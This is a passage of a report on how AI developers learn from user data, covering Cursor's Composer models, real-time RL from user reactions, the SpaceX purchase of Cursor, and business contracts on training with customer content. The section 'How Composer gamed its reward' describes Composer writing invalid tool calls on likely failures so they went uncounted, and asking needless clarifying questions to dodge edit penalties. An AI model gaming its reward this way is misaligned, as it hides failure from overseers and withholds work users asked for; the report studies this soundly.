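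For bigger jobs, Cursor's users still relied on models from companies that were building coding agents themselves. This was risky because those companies could withdraw access. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, an editor that competed with Cursor, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude models. Windsurf said it got less than five days' notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, another start-up bought what was left of Windsurf, and Anthropic restored the access.

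Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, although Cursor also competed with Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic apparently objected more to Windsurf's expected owner than to competition from the tool. Still, any company that sold access to other developers' models could see that it might lose those models within a week.

Cursor released Composer 1, its first model for agents, that October. In *Composer*, Willison (2025) reports finding no way to use the model outside Cursor's own software. Composer 1.5 followed, then Composer 2 in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 in May.

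### A new version every five hours

Developers usually train coding models on simulated tasks. A simulation can copy a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but the programmer is much harder to copy, since they may leave out part of what they want or change their mind when they see the result. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor also trained its Composer model on real users' reactions. Cursor made the method public in March 2026.

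Each cycle starts with the version of Composer that customers are already using. Cursor's software records how they respond, and Cursor turns billions of tokens from these interactions into reward signals. These presumably include whether a programmer kept an edit and whether the next message was a complaint, since Cursor later measured both. Training then adjusts all of the model's weights. Cursor tests the new version to make sure it hasn't become noticeably worse at anything, and releases it if it passes.

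The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Speed matters because the model then learns almost entirely from users' reactions to its current behaviour. If it learned from reactions to an older version, it might keep correcting a fault it no longer had and create a new one by overcorrecting.

This comes close to the continual learning that Patel expects, although Cursor still updates the model in batches. The learning is also pooled, because every customer gets the same new version. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor was also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would add private learning.

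Cursor tested the effect on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions among users who let the software choose a model. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent. If programmers had previously kept 80 edits in every 100, they would now keep about 82. Cursor gave no margin of error and did not report how many training cycles produced the gains. If a single cycle produced them, they can't have continued at that rate for long, because users who started at 80 in 100 would have kept every edit after about ten cycles, or roughly two days.

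These are still the clearest published measurements of how live user data affects a coding agent. They compare versions of the same model on real work. Quality improved slightly, and the largest of the three improvements was in speed.

The method also needs a lot of traffic. People's reactions are noisy, so Cursor has to combine very large batches of them to make any progress. A rival with a hundredth of Cursor's use might need up to three weeks to collect the data for one cycle. A small developer may therefore struggle to reach the scale at which the loop works at all. The simple model of two developers leaves out this minimum scale, because in it a developer can learn from any amount of data.

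### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer learned at least two ways to score well without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, the model writes an instruction called a tool call, which must be in the correct form. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it seemed likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

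Composer also exploited the reward in a way that was harder to spot, because it resembled what a good agent does when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and Composer learned to avoid penalties by answering risky requests with clarifying questions instead of writing code. The reward did not discourage unnecessary questions, and Jackson and colleagues say that Composer's rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor noticed the change through its monitoring and altered the reward.

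Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. A programmer who wants a bug fixed, for example, will object to endless questions. This is true only if the objection affects the reward. In the second case, it was Cursor's engineers who caught the problem.

The episode also affects how to read Cursor's 2.28 percent gain, because a larger share of a model's remaining edits will survive if it avoids risky ones, even if it gets less done. A figure for how much work the agent completed would make the gain easier to interpret.

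Training on an accountant's corrections would create a similar incentive. A bookkeeping agent that lost points only for corrected entries could improve its score by referring every difficult invoice to the finance department.

### Composer 2.5 against the frontier models

Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) gave Cursor's model a score of 62 on an index of three coding tests. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, with 66, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with 65, scored higher. At the settings that produced those scores, Opus cost $4.10 per task and GPT-5.5 cost $4.82. Composer 2.5 cost $0.07, or $0.44 for a version that worked about 30 percent faster.

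Cursor's cost advantage is large, but the comparison somewhat overstates it because the two leaders were running at their most expensive settings. At medium effort, comparable agents cost between $1.24 and $2.21 per task. These figures are also the prices customers pay, which may differ from the cost of running the models. For example, Cursor charged six times as much per token for the faster version of Composer 2.5, although both versions are equally intelligent.

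Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 percent on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, against 61.6 percent for Opus 4.7 at its default setting (Digital Applied, 2026). Cursor writes the tasks from its own engineers' sessions and does the scoring. It also trains Composer in the same software, with the same tools, that it uses for the test, so Composer should do well on it.

CursorBench has some advantages over public tests. Chan, Shalaby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Composer 2 Technical Report* that models may have seen the answers to public problems during training. They also found that the typical CursorBench task required changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and came with much shorter instructions. In one example, a programmer pastes in an error message, points to a file and some logs, and asks the agent to check for a bug. This is closer to how people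 ask for help at work. However, outsiders cannot verify the scores.

### Where the improvement came from

Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot and one of several open-weight models that had come close to the frontier. Cursor first continued Kimi's training on a large collection of text that was mostly code, then used RL on tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. Chan and colleagues compared Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 and with the leading models of the time.

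| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Kimi was about as good as Composer 1 on CursorBench and clearly better on the two public tests. Within a few months, a general model that anyone could download had caught up with Cursor's first specialised one. A firm that trains its own model can therefore lose its early lead, but it can also build its next model on the better general one.

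Cursor's further training raised Kimi's score by 25 points on CursorBench and by much less on the public tests. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests repairs to existing software in several programming languages, Moonshot reported a score of 73.0 for Kimi, almost the same as Composer 2's. Cursor seems to have made the model much better at the kind of work its customers do, but only a little better at repairing bugs from a clear description.

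User data probably helped by showing Cursor what that work was. Chan and colleagues say they chose practice tasks to reflect the product's most common uses. They also searched traces for moments when an earlier Composer had needed to look something up, and turned these into a quiz on programming knowledge. They used this and other tests to choose among three open-weight models. A developer without customers would have had to guess which tasks to train on and which gaps in knowledge mattered.

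Evidence that users' reactions produced most of the gain is harder to find. Cursor trained Composer 2 on practice tasks in simulated sessions, and it has not published a comparison of two models with the same base and computing power, only one of which learned from users. The closest thing to one is the test of real-time RL on Composer 1.5, which had effects of only a few percent. Composer 1.5 still scored 17 points below Composer 2 on CursorBench.

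Composer 2.5 shows the effect of the other ingredients more clearly because it started from the same version of Kimi as Composer 2, so a better base can't explain any of its 14-point gain on Artificial Analysis' index. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to more training, harder tasks and new methods, including 25 times as many synthetic tasks. To make one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program that has many automatic tests. Composer then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests check whether it has succeeded.

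Another method inserts a short hint, such as a list of available tools, at the point where Composer went wrong. Training then moves the model towards what it would have done with the hint, without changing how it handles the rest of the task. This gives more precise feedback than a single score for a job with hundreds of steps and, like the previous method, doesn't require customers.

Almost nine-tenths of the gain came from one of the index's three tests, a set of difficult problems in existing code. Composer's score on that test rose from 12 to 47 percent, while its scores on the other two rose by 2 and 3 points. This pattern would be more likely if the new practice tasks resembled those difficult problems than if the gain came mainly from millions of users reacting to all kinds of ordinary work.

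Cursor came near the frontier by spending heavily on computing power as well as by having the right data. It reported that its own training accounted for about 85 percent of the computing power that went into Composer 2.5, more than five times what Moonshot had used on the base model, Kimi. This doesn't mean that Cursor supplied 85 percent of the model's ability, since without Kimi it would have had to teach the model language and general knowledge first.

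A smaller experiment in the technical report supports the same view. Chan and colleagues gave three copies of another open-weight model different amounts of extra training on code, then trained each with the same RL process. The copies that were better at predicting code before RL earned higher rewards after it.

Synthetic tasks work unusually well for programming because a computer can check the model's work by running tests. An accounting software maker could delete a month of entries and ask a model to reconstruct them, but checking the result against the bank balance would catch only some mistakes. It wouldn't show, for example, whether a delivery van should have been recorded as an asset rather than an expense. User data may therefore matter more in bookkeeping than it did for Composer, even though bookkeeping produces less of it.

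### SpaceX buys the company

In April 2026 Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that develops the Grok models. The two were soon training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much computing power. In June, days after its shares began trading, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in SpaceX shares (Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). The purchase closed on 14 August.

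Cursor (2026) explained the sale by emphasising access to what it called the largest fleet of AI chips in the world, which would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. Musk's company had chips but trailed OpenAI and Anthropic, while Cursor had customers, records of their work and a model that had reached third place by building on other developers' base models.

SpaceXAI and Cursor released Grok 4.5 in July, five weeks before the purchase closed. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", which covered how programmers worked with their code and with AI agents. A partnership was therefore enough for one company to train its general model on data from another company's product.

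The training data for Grok 4.5 mistakenly included an earlier copy of Cursor's own code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor left that test out of its published results and removed the code for future models. *The Information* reported a potentially more serious problem in *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. The investigation concerned the development of Grok Bot, a personal agent that SpaceX's AI unit introduced in August. An investigation alone does not establish that SpaceX trained on confidential data, but it does show that keeping data apart becomes a practical problem as well as a contractual one once two companies build products together.

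OpenAI responded to the purchase much as Anthropic had responded to the expected sale of Windsurf. In late August it announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). Cursor was in a stronger position than Windsurf had been, since it already offered Grok 4.5 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). But programmers had liked having an independent editor partly because they could choose among all the leading models, and the sale put that choice at risk.

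Cursor's name may gradually disappear as well. Kay reports in *Cursor Maps Out Branding, Other Changes as SpaceX Acquisition Nears* that managers told staff they would probably stop using the name for new products, though there were no immediate plans to rename the coding assistant.

### Grok's rank after the partnership

Grok improved sharply at first. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) put Grok 4.5 16 points above Grok 4.3 on its index of general ability. As a coding agent, Grok 4.5 ranked third, just below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it cost less than half as much per task as GPT-5.5.

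Cursor's data accounts for only part of Grok 4.5's improvement. The model was three times as large as its predecessor, and Cursor had also contributed training methods and experienced researchers. The companies had made new practice tasks as well, many of them designed so that even the best existing models would fail. Cursor estimated that some of these tasks would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build by hand.

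Grok then did worse relative to its competitors. The table compares the July result with later ones from Artificial Analysis' *Claude CodeとGrok Build*, *CodexとGrok Build*, *Grok BuildとOpencode*, *Claude Code vs. Grok Build* and *Coding Agent Benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its coding index several times, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The same model, Grok 4.5, scored 76 in July and 64 in August.

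| Time or index version | Grok | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5: 76 | Fable 5 slightly higher, GPT-5.5 about level |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.5: 64 | Claude Opus 5: 68, GPT-5.6 Sol: 65 |
| Version 1.5 | Grok 4.6: 47 | GLM-5.3: 54 |
| Late November 2026 | Grok 4.7: 42 | Claude Fable 5.2: 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro: 49 |

By late November Grok was 16 points behind the best version of Claude Code, and also behind a newer model from Moonshot, whose older model had been the base for Composer. Grok 4.7 was slightly better than Fable 5.2 at answering questions about a codebase, but scored only half as much on long command-line tasks. The new tests may simply emphasise Grok's weaknesses more than the old ones did.

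Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that Grok 4.7 scored 46.3 percent on a version of CursorBench, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 51.8 percent. Grok trailed even though SpaceXAI, Cursor's new owner, had trillions of tokens of Cursor's data and Cursor had designed the test. This suggests that Cursor's data was not rare enough to keep SpaceXAI ahead. It doesn't show that coding data is unimportant, because Anthropic has records from Claude Code.

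Some evidence also suggests that coding skill might carry over to other work, as Prüfer and Schottmüller's domino effect would require. Grok 4.7 scored 19.6 percent on a test of legal tasks, nearly three times Fable 5.1's score. But SpaceXAI and Cursor had also trained the Grok models on professional work besides coding, so programmers' data may not have contributed to the result.

### What another trade could copy

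An accounting software maker would be in much the same position as Cursor was, and could also choose among several open-weight models to train. Cursor's progress supports the case for dispersal, because a company that had never built a general model from scratch came within four points of the best coding agents and offered a much cheaper product. Cursor needed customers so that it could learn what to train for. It also needed a strong free base model, a lot of computing power and a way to generate practice tasks, which many software companies would find harder to obtain.

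The sale supports the case for concentration, since a developer with far more computing power absorbed the independent company and its data. It resembles the deal Forethought imagined, in which a developer pays for a firm's data with its own shares. The $60 billion also bought a product, its customers and a research team, so we can't tell from the price what the data was worth. The payment went to Cursor's shareholders, while the programmers whose reactions had trained Composer got, at most, better and cheaper models.

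But the buyer, SpaceXAI, was behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and it used the partnership to catch up with them, at least for a few months. There was one fewer independent model maker, but competition among the largest developers was closer than before. If Anthropic had bought Cursor instead, the same records would have gone to a company that was already ahead.

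## Business customers: who may learn from a company's work

SpaceXAI could train Grok on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data because the two companies were partners. Most business customers instead have standard contracts, in which the large developers promise not to train on what businesses send them. In the delivery van example, the developer is therefore not allowed to learn from the accountant's correction. But this promise may not last, and the accountant's company may not be able to do anything useful with a correction it keeps to itself.

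### What the contracts allow

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customer content means whatever the customer submits and whatever the model produces in reply. Under the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. William Dinneen and Ben Vagle, law students at Stanford, quoted the same sentence from OpenAI's agreement in August 2026 and reported that every major AI provider has promised not to train on business customers' data.

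| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on customer content | Only if the customer opts in | Only if the customer explicitly agrees |
| Feedback from the customer | Anthropic may use it | OpenAI may use it without restriction or payment |
| Customer's use of the service to train AI models | No competing models | No competing models, with some exceptions |
| Limit on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
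| Lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or breach of confidentiality |

Feedback is the main exception to both promises. An accountant who corrects the van entry in the ledger gives the developer no feedback, but clicking a thumbs-down button and explaining the mistake may count as feedback. Feedback is off by default on OpenAI's testing page, but if a business switches it on, an employee who marks an answer as bad can send OpenAI the whole conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

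These contracts prevent pooled learning where the data would be most useful. Developers can't learn from a business's finished accounts, only from consumers' chats, which rarely include outcomes. Coding is a partial exception because many programmers work under personal subscriptions, which the promises to businesses don't cover. An accountant who pastes a ledger into a personal chatbot account likewise gives the developer data it couldn't learn from under the employer's contract.

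The simple model of two developers illustrates how much this weakens the data flywheel. In the earlier example with some bought data, the loop gain fell from 1.0 to 0.75 when half of each developer's customers refused. If nine in ten refuse, it falls to 0.25, because each developer then learns mostly from bought data.

Withholding the correction from the developer doesn't automatically help the company. Unless the company saves the correction and gives it to the agent in some form, neither the company nor the developer will learn from it, and the agent may get the next van wrong too.

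### Paying twice

Satya Nadella of Microsoft has argued throughout 2026 that companies should do this learning themselves. At the World Economic Forum in January, he said that a firm must be able to put its tacit knowledge, what its people know but have never written down, into the weights of a model it controls. He said a firm that can't is "leaking enterprise value to some model company somewhere" (quoted in Gray 2026, *The Erosion of Corporate Sovereignty*). heise online's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* reports that he called the location of the data centre the least important factor, although European politicians tend to worry about where their data sits.

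In a June post, Satya Nadella argued that a firm should own private tests of whether the AI does the firm's work well, practice environments built from the firm's own traces, and a searchable store of what its people know (Waters, 2026, *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem, Not Just the Model*). The firm should then be able to replace the general model without losing the expertise it has built up. Nadella feared that a few models would otherwise absorb whole industries' knowledge, which would then be sold back to those industries, and he compared this to the way outsourcing had hollowed out manufacturing towns.

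His July essay, "The Reverse Information Paradox", explained the mechanism, starting from a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Suppose a consultant knows a way to cut a company's tax bill. The company can't judge what the idea is worth until it hears it, but then it no longer needs to pay. Sellers of information therefore struggle to get a fair price. Patents partly solve this problem, because an inventor who holds one can reveal an invention without losing the right to charge for it.

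Nadella argues that with AI, the buyer gives information away. A bookkeeping agent works badly until someone tells it how the company accounts for its Polish vans, and the more the company explains, the better the agent gets. "You essentially pay for intelligence twice," he wrote, first in money and then in know-how. PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* (2026) quotes him as saying that the knowledge escapes through prompts, the tools that agents use and, above all, the corrections people make. He wants each firm's data, traces, tests and adapted weights kept within a boundary that nothing crosses without the firm's consent.

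This is hard to reconcile with the contracts, in which OpenAI and Anthropic promise business customers not to train on their prompts and corrections. Nadella also complains that AI providers reserve the right to learn from how customers use their products, which is true of consumer accounts but mostly not of business ones. He may mean usage data that doesn't count as customer content, or he may expect the promises to weaken. PPC Land points out that the essay doesn't measure how much knowledge leaks or cite any research that does.

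Arrow's original paradox also applies to a company that wants to sell its data. A developer can't tell how much a year of corrected ledgers would improve its model until it has trained on them, and by then it already has the benefit. It could test a sample first, but the sample may already contain the valuable part, such as the treatment of the Polish vans. Developers therefore have a reason to offer low, standard prices for data they haven't seen, and companies with unusually good data have a reason to refuse.

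In a June interview published as Latent Space's *Satya Nadella*, Nadella also said that models need only a few samples to learn what is new about something, so a firm's main task is to protect those samples. If he is right, a single careless disclosure could erase a company's advantage, which supports his warning. But a much smaller developer would also see enough samples to keep up with the leader, which weakens the case for a data flywheel. Patel's estimate that each skill takes hundreds of experts suggests that models need much more data, though learning one fact about vans is a much smaller job than learning a trade.

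### Microsoft's interest in the argument

Microsoft sells cloud services for storing a firm's data and for testing and training models. Javaid Sofi, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, describes Nadella's advice as a way to make AI models, a complement to those services, cheaper. Customers who can easily swap one model for another will pay less for models and have more left to spend on the computing and tools around them. Microsoft did something similar when it licensed MS-DOS to every PC maker that wanted it, and it kept its profits while the makers competed theirs away.

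The figures fit this reading. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had revenue of more than $75 billion in the 2025 financial year, while Sofi cites an estimate that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, brings in $2 to $4 billion a year. Azure's catalogue offers more than 11,000 models from many suppliers, and Microsoft earns money whichever a customer picks. However, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after October 2025, a stake then worth around $135 billion, so it would also gain if OpenAI captured most of the value.

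A firm that follows the advice may become dependent on a different supplier. Its traces, tests and practice environments would be stored in one company's cloud and connected to that company's tools. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 63 percent of the cloud market, and Britain's competition regulator found that technical barriers, fees for moving data out and software licences keep customers from switching. Sofi accepts that firms should be able to switch models, but thinks they also need to be able to move everything built around the model. From January 2027, the European Union's Data Act will help a little by banning fees for moving data out.

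Alex Karp has made the same argument as Nadella and, like him, has a commercial interest in it. His company, Palantir, sells software that lets firms use any model without exposing their data. In July he said business customers were privately "livid" with their AI suppliers, according to Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*. Microsoft has faced the same suspicion. In 2024 about half of the data chiefs in one survey had paused or restricted Copilot over such worries, according to The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice*.

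### Whether a developer could replace its customers

Dinneen and Vagle, who have no such products to sell, go further and warn that a developer could learn a trade from the companies that use its models and then compete with them. They think software, law and finance are most exposed, because employees in those fields put the substance of the business into their requests. A lawyer who asks an AI to revise a brief reveals the legal strategy. When hundreds of people at one firm use the same model, the developer could also combine their requests and learn more about the firm than any one employee knows.

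The developer might get this data openly, by paying for it or by refusing to supply its best model to companies that won't share. It might also take the data secretly, by breaking the contract or exploiting a gap in it. With today's methods, it would have to store the data until the next training run, which would leave evidence. A model capable of continual learning could learn during the session, so the developer would not need to store the data.

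The contracts have gaps that could let developers learn from customers' work. Dinneen and Vagle argue that "Customer Content" may not cover patterns of behaviour, usage records, or summaries that the developer generates but never shows the customer. Anthropic has published a method for sorting anonymised conversations into categories. A ban on training models might also leave a developer free to use the data in other ways, such as writing tests, adjusting its models' standing instructions or deciding which model handles which request.

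Other clauses in the same contracts close some of these gaps. OpenAI agrees to use customer content only as needed to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Dinneen and Vagle recommend this kind of closed list of permitted uses. Anthropic treats customer content as confidential and may use it only to exercise its rights and carry out its duties under the contract. On a plain reading, neither company may turn a customer's ledgers into a test for its next model. The contracts less clearly protect information about usage, such as how often accountants overrule the agent.

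Enforcement is a bigger problem. Only the developer knows what went into a training run, so a customer would probably need a whistleblower to discover a breach. Even then, the contract would limit damages. If the company with the van paid Anthropic $50,000 a year and Anthropic trained on its ledgers anyway, the company could recover at most $50,000, and nothing for lost profits. It could also seek an order to make Anthropic stop. OpenAI's limit has an exception for wilful misconduct, so it would probably not apply to deliberate training on forbidden data.

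Losing other customers would presumably deter a developer more than any award of damages. Anthropic gets much of its revenue from businesses, and many of them would leave if they learned that it had secretly trained on their records. This protection is weaker if the customers have no other developer to switch to.

Trade secret law would help a company only in narrow cases. The company has to identify the particular secret that someone took, show that the secret is valuable because others don't know it, and show that it took reasonable steps to protect it. A customer list would qualify, but the general skill that a model might pick up from ten thousand corrections is much harder to describe, and few of the individual corrections would be secrets. Even if the company won, a court might award royalties but would be unlikely to order the deletion of an entire model.

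American antitrust law gives business customers little protection against a developer that demands their data and later competes with them. When the developer demands the data, the two companies aren't competitors, and the law doesn't generally stop a powerful supplier from imposing harsh terms. When the developer later enters the customer's market, a court would usually see a new competitor as good for competition. European law does cover the exploitation of customers. The European Commission investigated Amazon over claims that it used sellers' private data to compete with them, and Amazon promised to stop. But such cases take years, and the Commission has not put AI services on the list of platforms covered by the Digital Markets Act.

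Dinneen and Vagle say it is unclear whether any developer is doing this, and that customers' requests may not contain the tacit knowledge a competitor would need. For now, they suggest measures short of strict rules, such as outside audits of training data and legal protection for companies that compare the terms they have negotiated. The kind of rule they have in mind for AI already applies to telephone companies, which may not use what they learn from carrying a customer's calls to market other services without consent.

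They mention that developers are already displacing start-ups by adding features to products like ChatGPT. Developers don't need anyone's secrets to do this, and they could also learn a trade by hiring people who practise it, as Forethought imagined, so the contracts can't keep a developer out of a customer's industry.

### The retention rule for Claude Fable 5

In August, Dinneen and Vagle pointed to Anthropic's leading model as an early sign of what a developer can demand when its model has no equal. Some businesses had been using Claude with zero data retention, meaning Anthropic did not keep their requests or the model's replies, but Anthropic would not offer this for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps both for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to hold them longer. Under Anthropic's *Service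 Specific Terms*, this rule overrides any earlier promise of zero retention.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives a security reason for the rule. People who misuse a powerful model can spread an attack over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request on its own and then deletes it will miss the pattern. Some attackers also use credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without a record of normal use. Anthropic denies that it wanted the data for training. It says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will.

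The reason is plausible, and Anthropic's changes to the rule support it. Many customers, particularly in regulated industries, found the rule difficult to accept. Anthropic then worked with more than 100 of them on a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the records for signs of serious misuse and sends any warning to the customer's staff. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. A developer that wanted the records for training would have given up a lot by making these changes.

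Anthropic consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presented the end of the retention requirement as the result of pressure from such customers. Smaller companies may not benefit, because Anthropic's *API and data retention* still lists 30-day retention as the rule for models up to Fable 5.2 unless Anthropic has expressly authorised an exception.

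The episode is the closest thing so far to Patel's prediction that developers will withhold their best models from customers who refuse to share data. Anthropic attached a data condition to its best model, and its largest customers got the condition changed within months. But the condition was about storing data, and Anthropic had less reason to insist on that than it would have to insist on getting data that kept its models ahead. If models start learning continually, zero retention will protect customers less, and they will have to rely on the ban on training.

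### What a company can keep

A company that decides to learn from its own work can keep tests, traces and adapted weights. Nadella thinks private tests may be the most valuable. The company with the van could collect 200 past invoices, along with the entries its accountants finally agreed on, and run any new agent on them before buying it. To check whether a company controls its own AI, he suggests replacing the model and seeing whether performance on the company's tests can still improve.

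Weights are the least durable of the three. When a company adapts a model to its work, it can't simply move the changes to a better model. Cursor's first specialised model lost its lead within months, but Cursor could reuse what it knew about its customers' work to train the next one. Tests and traces also keep their value when a company switches models, although Sofi notes that the switch still takes some rebuilding because models behave differently and use different formats.

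Waters criticises Nadella's term "token capital" for blurring these differences. A company may own its tests, rent its model and be unsure who controls the traces, yet the term covers all three.

Microsoft gave an example at its developer conference in June, using Land O'Lakes, an American farm cooperative. As Nadella described it to Latent Space, the demonstration began by having OpenAI's GPT-5.5 do the work and collecting traces of how it did so. A much smaller reasoning model, with about five billion parameters, then scored higher, and a model of that size should be far cheaper to run. Nadella didn't give the scores, the number of traces or the cost of the training, and a demonstration at a sales event is likely to show the method at its best.

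The result is believable because the task is narrow, and a small model doesn't need most of GPT-5.5's knowledge to do it. It also fits the experience of C3 AI, which trained its own model because general ones lacked knowledge of its in-house programming system. But OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5.5, so the small model may no longer be ahead. If it isn't, Land O'Lakes would have to decide whether the model's lower running cost justifies a few more mistakes, or whether to collect new traces and train again.

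The demonstration also raises a legal question, because the traces contained GPT-5.5's answers. A customer owns the answers it receives from OpenAI but, with some exceptions, may not use them to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. Anthropic has a similar rule. It is debatable whether a farm cooperative's internal model competes with OpenAI. A bookkeeping model that an accounting software maker sold to thousands of firms would be much more likely to compete. To be safe, a company could train only on what its accountants wrote, but their corrections make little sense without the agent's mistakes. Nadella expects businesses to demand the right to train on the answers they have paid for.

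All of this is easier for a large company. PPC Land observes that Nadella's July essay doesn't explain how a firm without engineers could build its own practice environments. For the company with the van, the realistic options are written instructions for the agent about Polish vans, which cost almost nothing, and a small set of test invoices. These would preserve most of what is specific to its books, but they wouldn't make the underlying model better at bookkeeping.

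### What developers offer for data

Developers offer businesses a little in return for their data. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, organisations that build on its models can get up to a million free tokens a day on larger models and ten million on smaller ones if they qualify and agree to share their traffic. The limits are a quarter of those amounts for organisations on lower usage tiers. OpenAI introduced the offer as a temporary programme in December 2024, but it is still running and now covers models as recent as GPT-5.6.

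The price doesn't depend on what the tokens contain, as one would expect from Arrow's paradox, so participants earn as much for a million tokens of small talk as for a million tokens of expert corrections. OpenAI also asks participants not to include anything sensitive, confidential or proprietary, and it doesn't let Enterprise customers share their traffic at all. The offer is therefore unlikely to attract the ledgers, contracts and design files that Reed thinks developers need.

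Under separate terms, OpenAI lets a company that shares its tests run them free up to seven times a week. A company that shares its data for customising a model through RL pays less to use the resulting model. If Nadella is right that private tests may be a company's most valuable intellectual property, seven free runs a week is very little to receive in exchange for them.

Anthropic's offer is narrower. A business that joins the Development Partner Program lets Anthropic train on its Claude Code sessions and keep them for up to two years, even if the business later leaves (*About the Development Partner Program*). In June 2025 Anthropic was giving participants a 30 percent discount, but it ran only until the end of July, and the current program description doesn't mention any payment. Anthropic may have found that enough companies would share their sessions for free, or that the data wasn't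 worth the discount.

A company can get far more, as Cursor did when its partnership with SpaceXAI gave it much more computing power. But Cursor had records from a great many programmers and already knew how to train a model on them, while most companies have only their own records.

### Bargaining power

Customers are in a fairly strong position as long as several developers sell models of about the same quality. A developer that began training on business data without permission would lose customers to those that didn't. Customers could also switch to open-weight models, the best of which are only a few months behind. Nolan reports that open models accounted for 29 percent of the traffic through a service that connects applications to AI models, run by the software company Vercel. Vercel's customers are mostly software developers, who can switch more easily than a bank could, so the share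 among large companies is probably lower. Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, said he was seeing companies move to open models, partly to save money.

Companies have another reason to keep more than one supplier. When the US government temporarily blocked access to Fable 5, anyone who relied on it alone had to find a substitute quickly. A company that has practised switching suppliers to prepare for such a disruption can also leave a developer that demands its data.

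Nadella has given different accounts of how much power developers have. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems*, he said in March 2025 that models were becoming commodities. In June 2026 he warned that a few models might capture most of the economic value. Both could happen, but not at the same time. No developer can insist on a customer's data if models are interchangeable, but if one model is far better than the rest, its developer can make customers choose between sharing data and falling behind competitors who do share.

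The contracts would not prevent this. Anthropic can change its standard terms or end a contract on 30 days' notice. Changes can't apply retroactively, so records a customer has already submitted would stay protected. But a company that has spent a year teaching an agent its business may well accept worse terms for the next year's records, because switching suppliers would mean starting again. Switching is easier if the company has kept its tests and traces.

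Individual customers also have different interests from customers as a group. A bookkeeping client that shares its corrections for a discount loses very little, because its competitors' agents would improve only slightly. But if ten thousand clients do the same, the developer gets a large body of corrected ledgers in exchange for small discounts. A trade association could ask for more on behalf of all of them.

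An accounting software maker could do the same, but it would need its customers' consent to pool their corrections. HubSpot, which makes marketing software, found in July 2026 that such consent is hard to get. It published terms for a feature that would use participating customers' accounts to build a shared commercial dataset. Customers asked how this related to a separate setting that let HubSpot train its AI models on their data, and HubSpot withdrew the terms within four days, PPC Land reports.

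## Expert data and practice tasks that developers buy

A developer that isn't allowed to train on its customers' ledgers can still pay accountants to keep an invented company's books while software records each step, or to write exercises for a model to practise on. It can do this without having any customers in accounting. Several companies now recruit experts and build practice tasks for developers. The more of this work a developer can buy, the less it matters who has the most users, although funding may then matter more.

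### Demonstrations and Project Mercury

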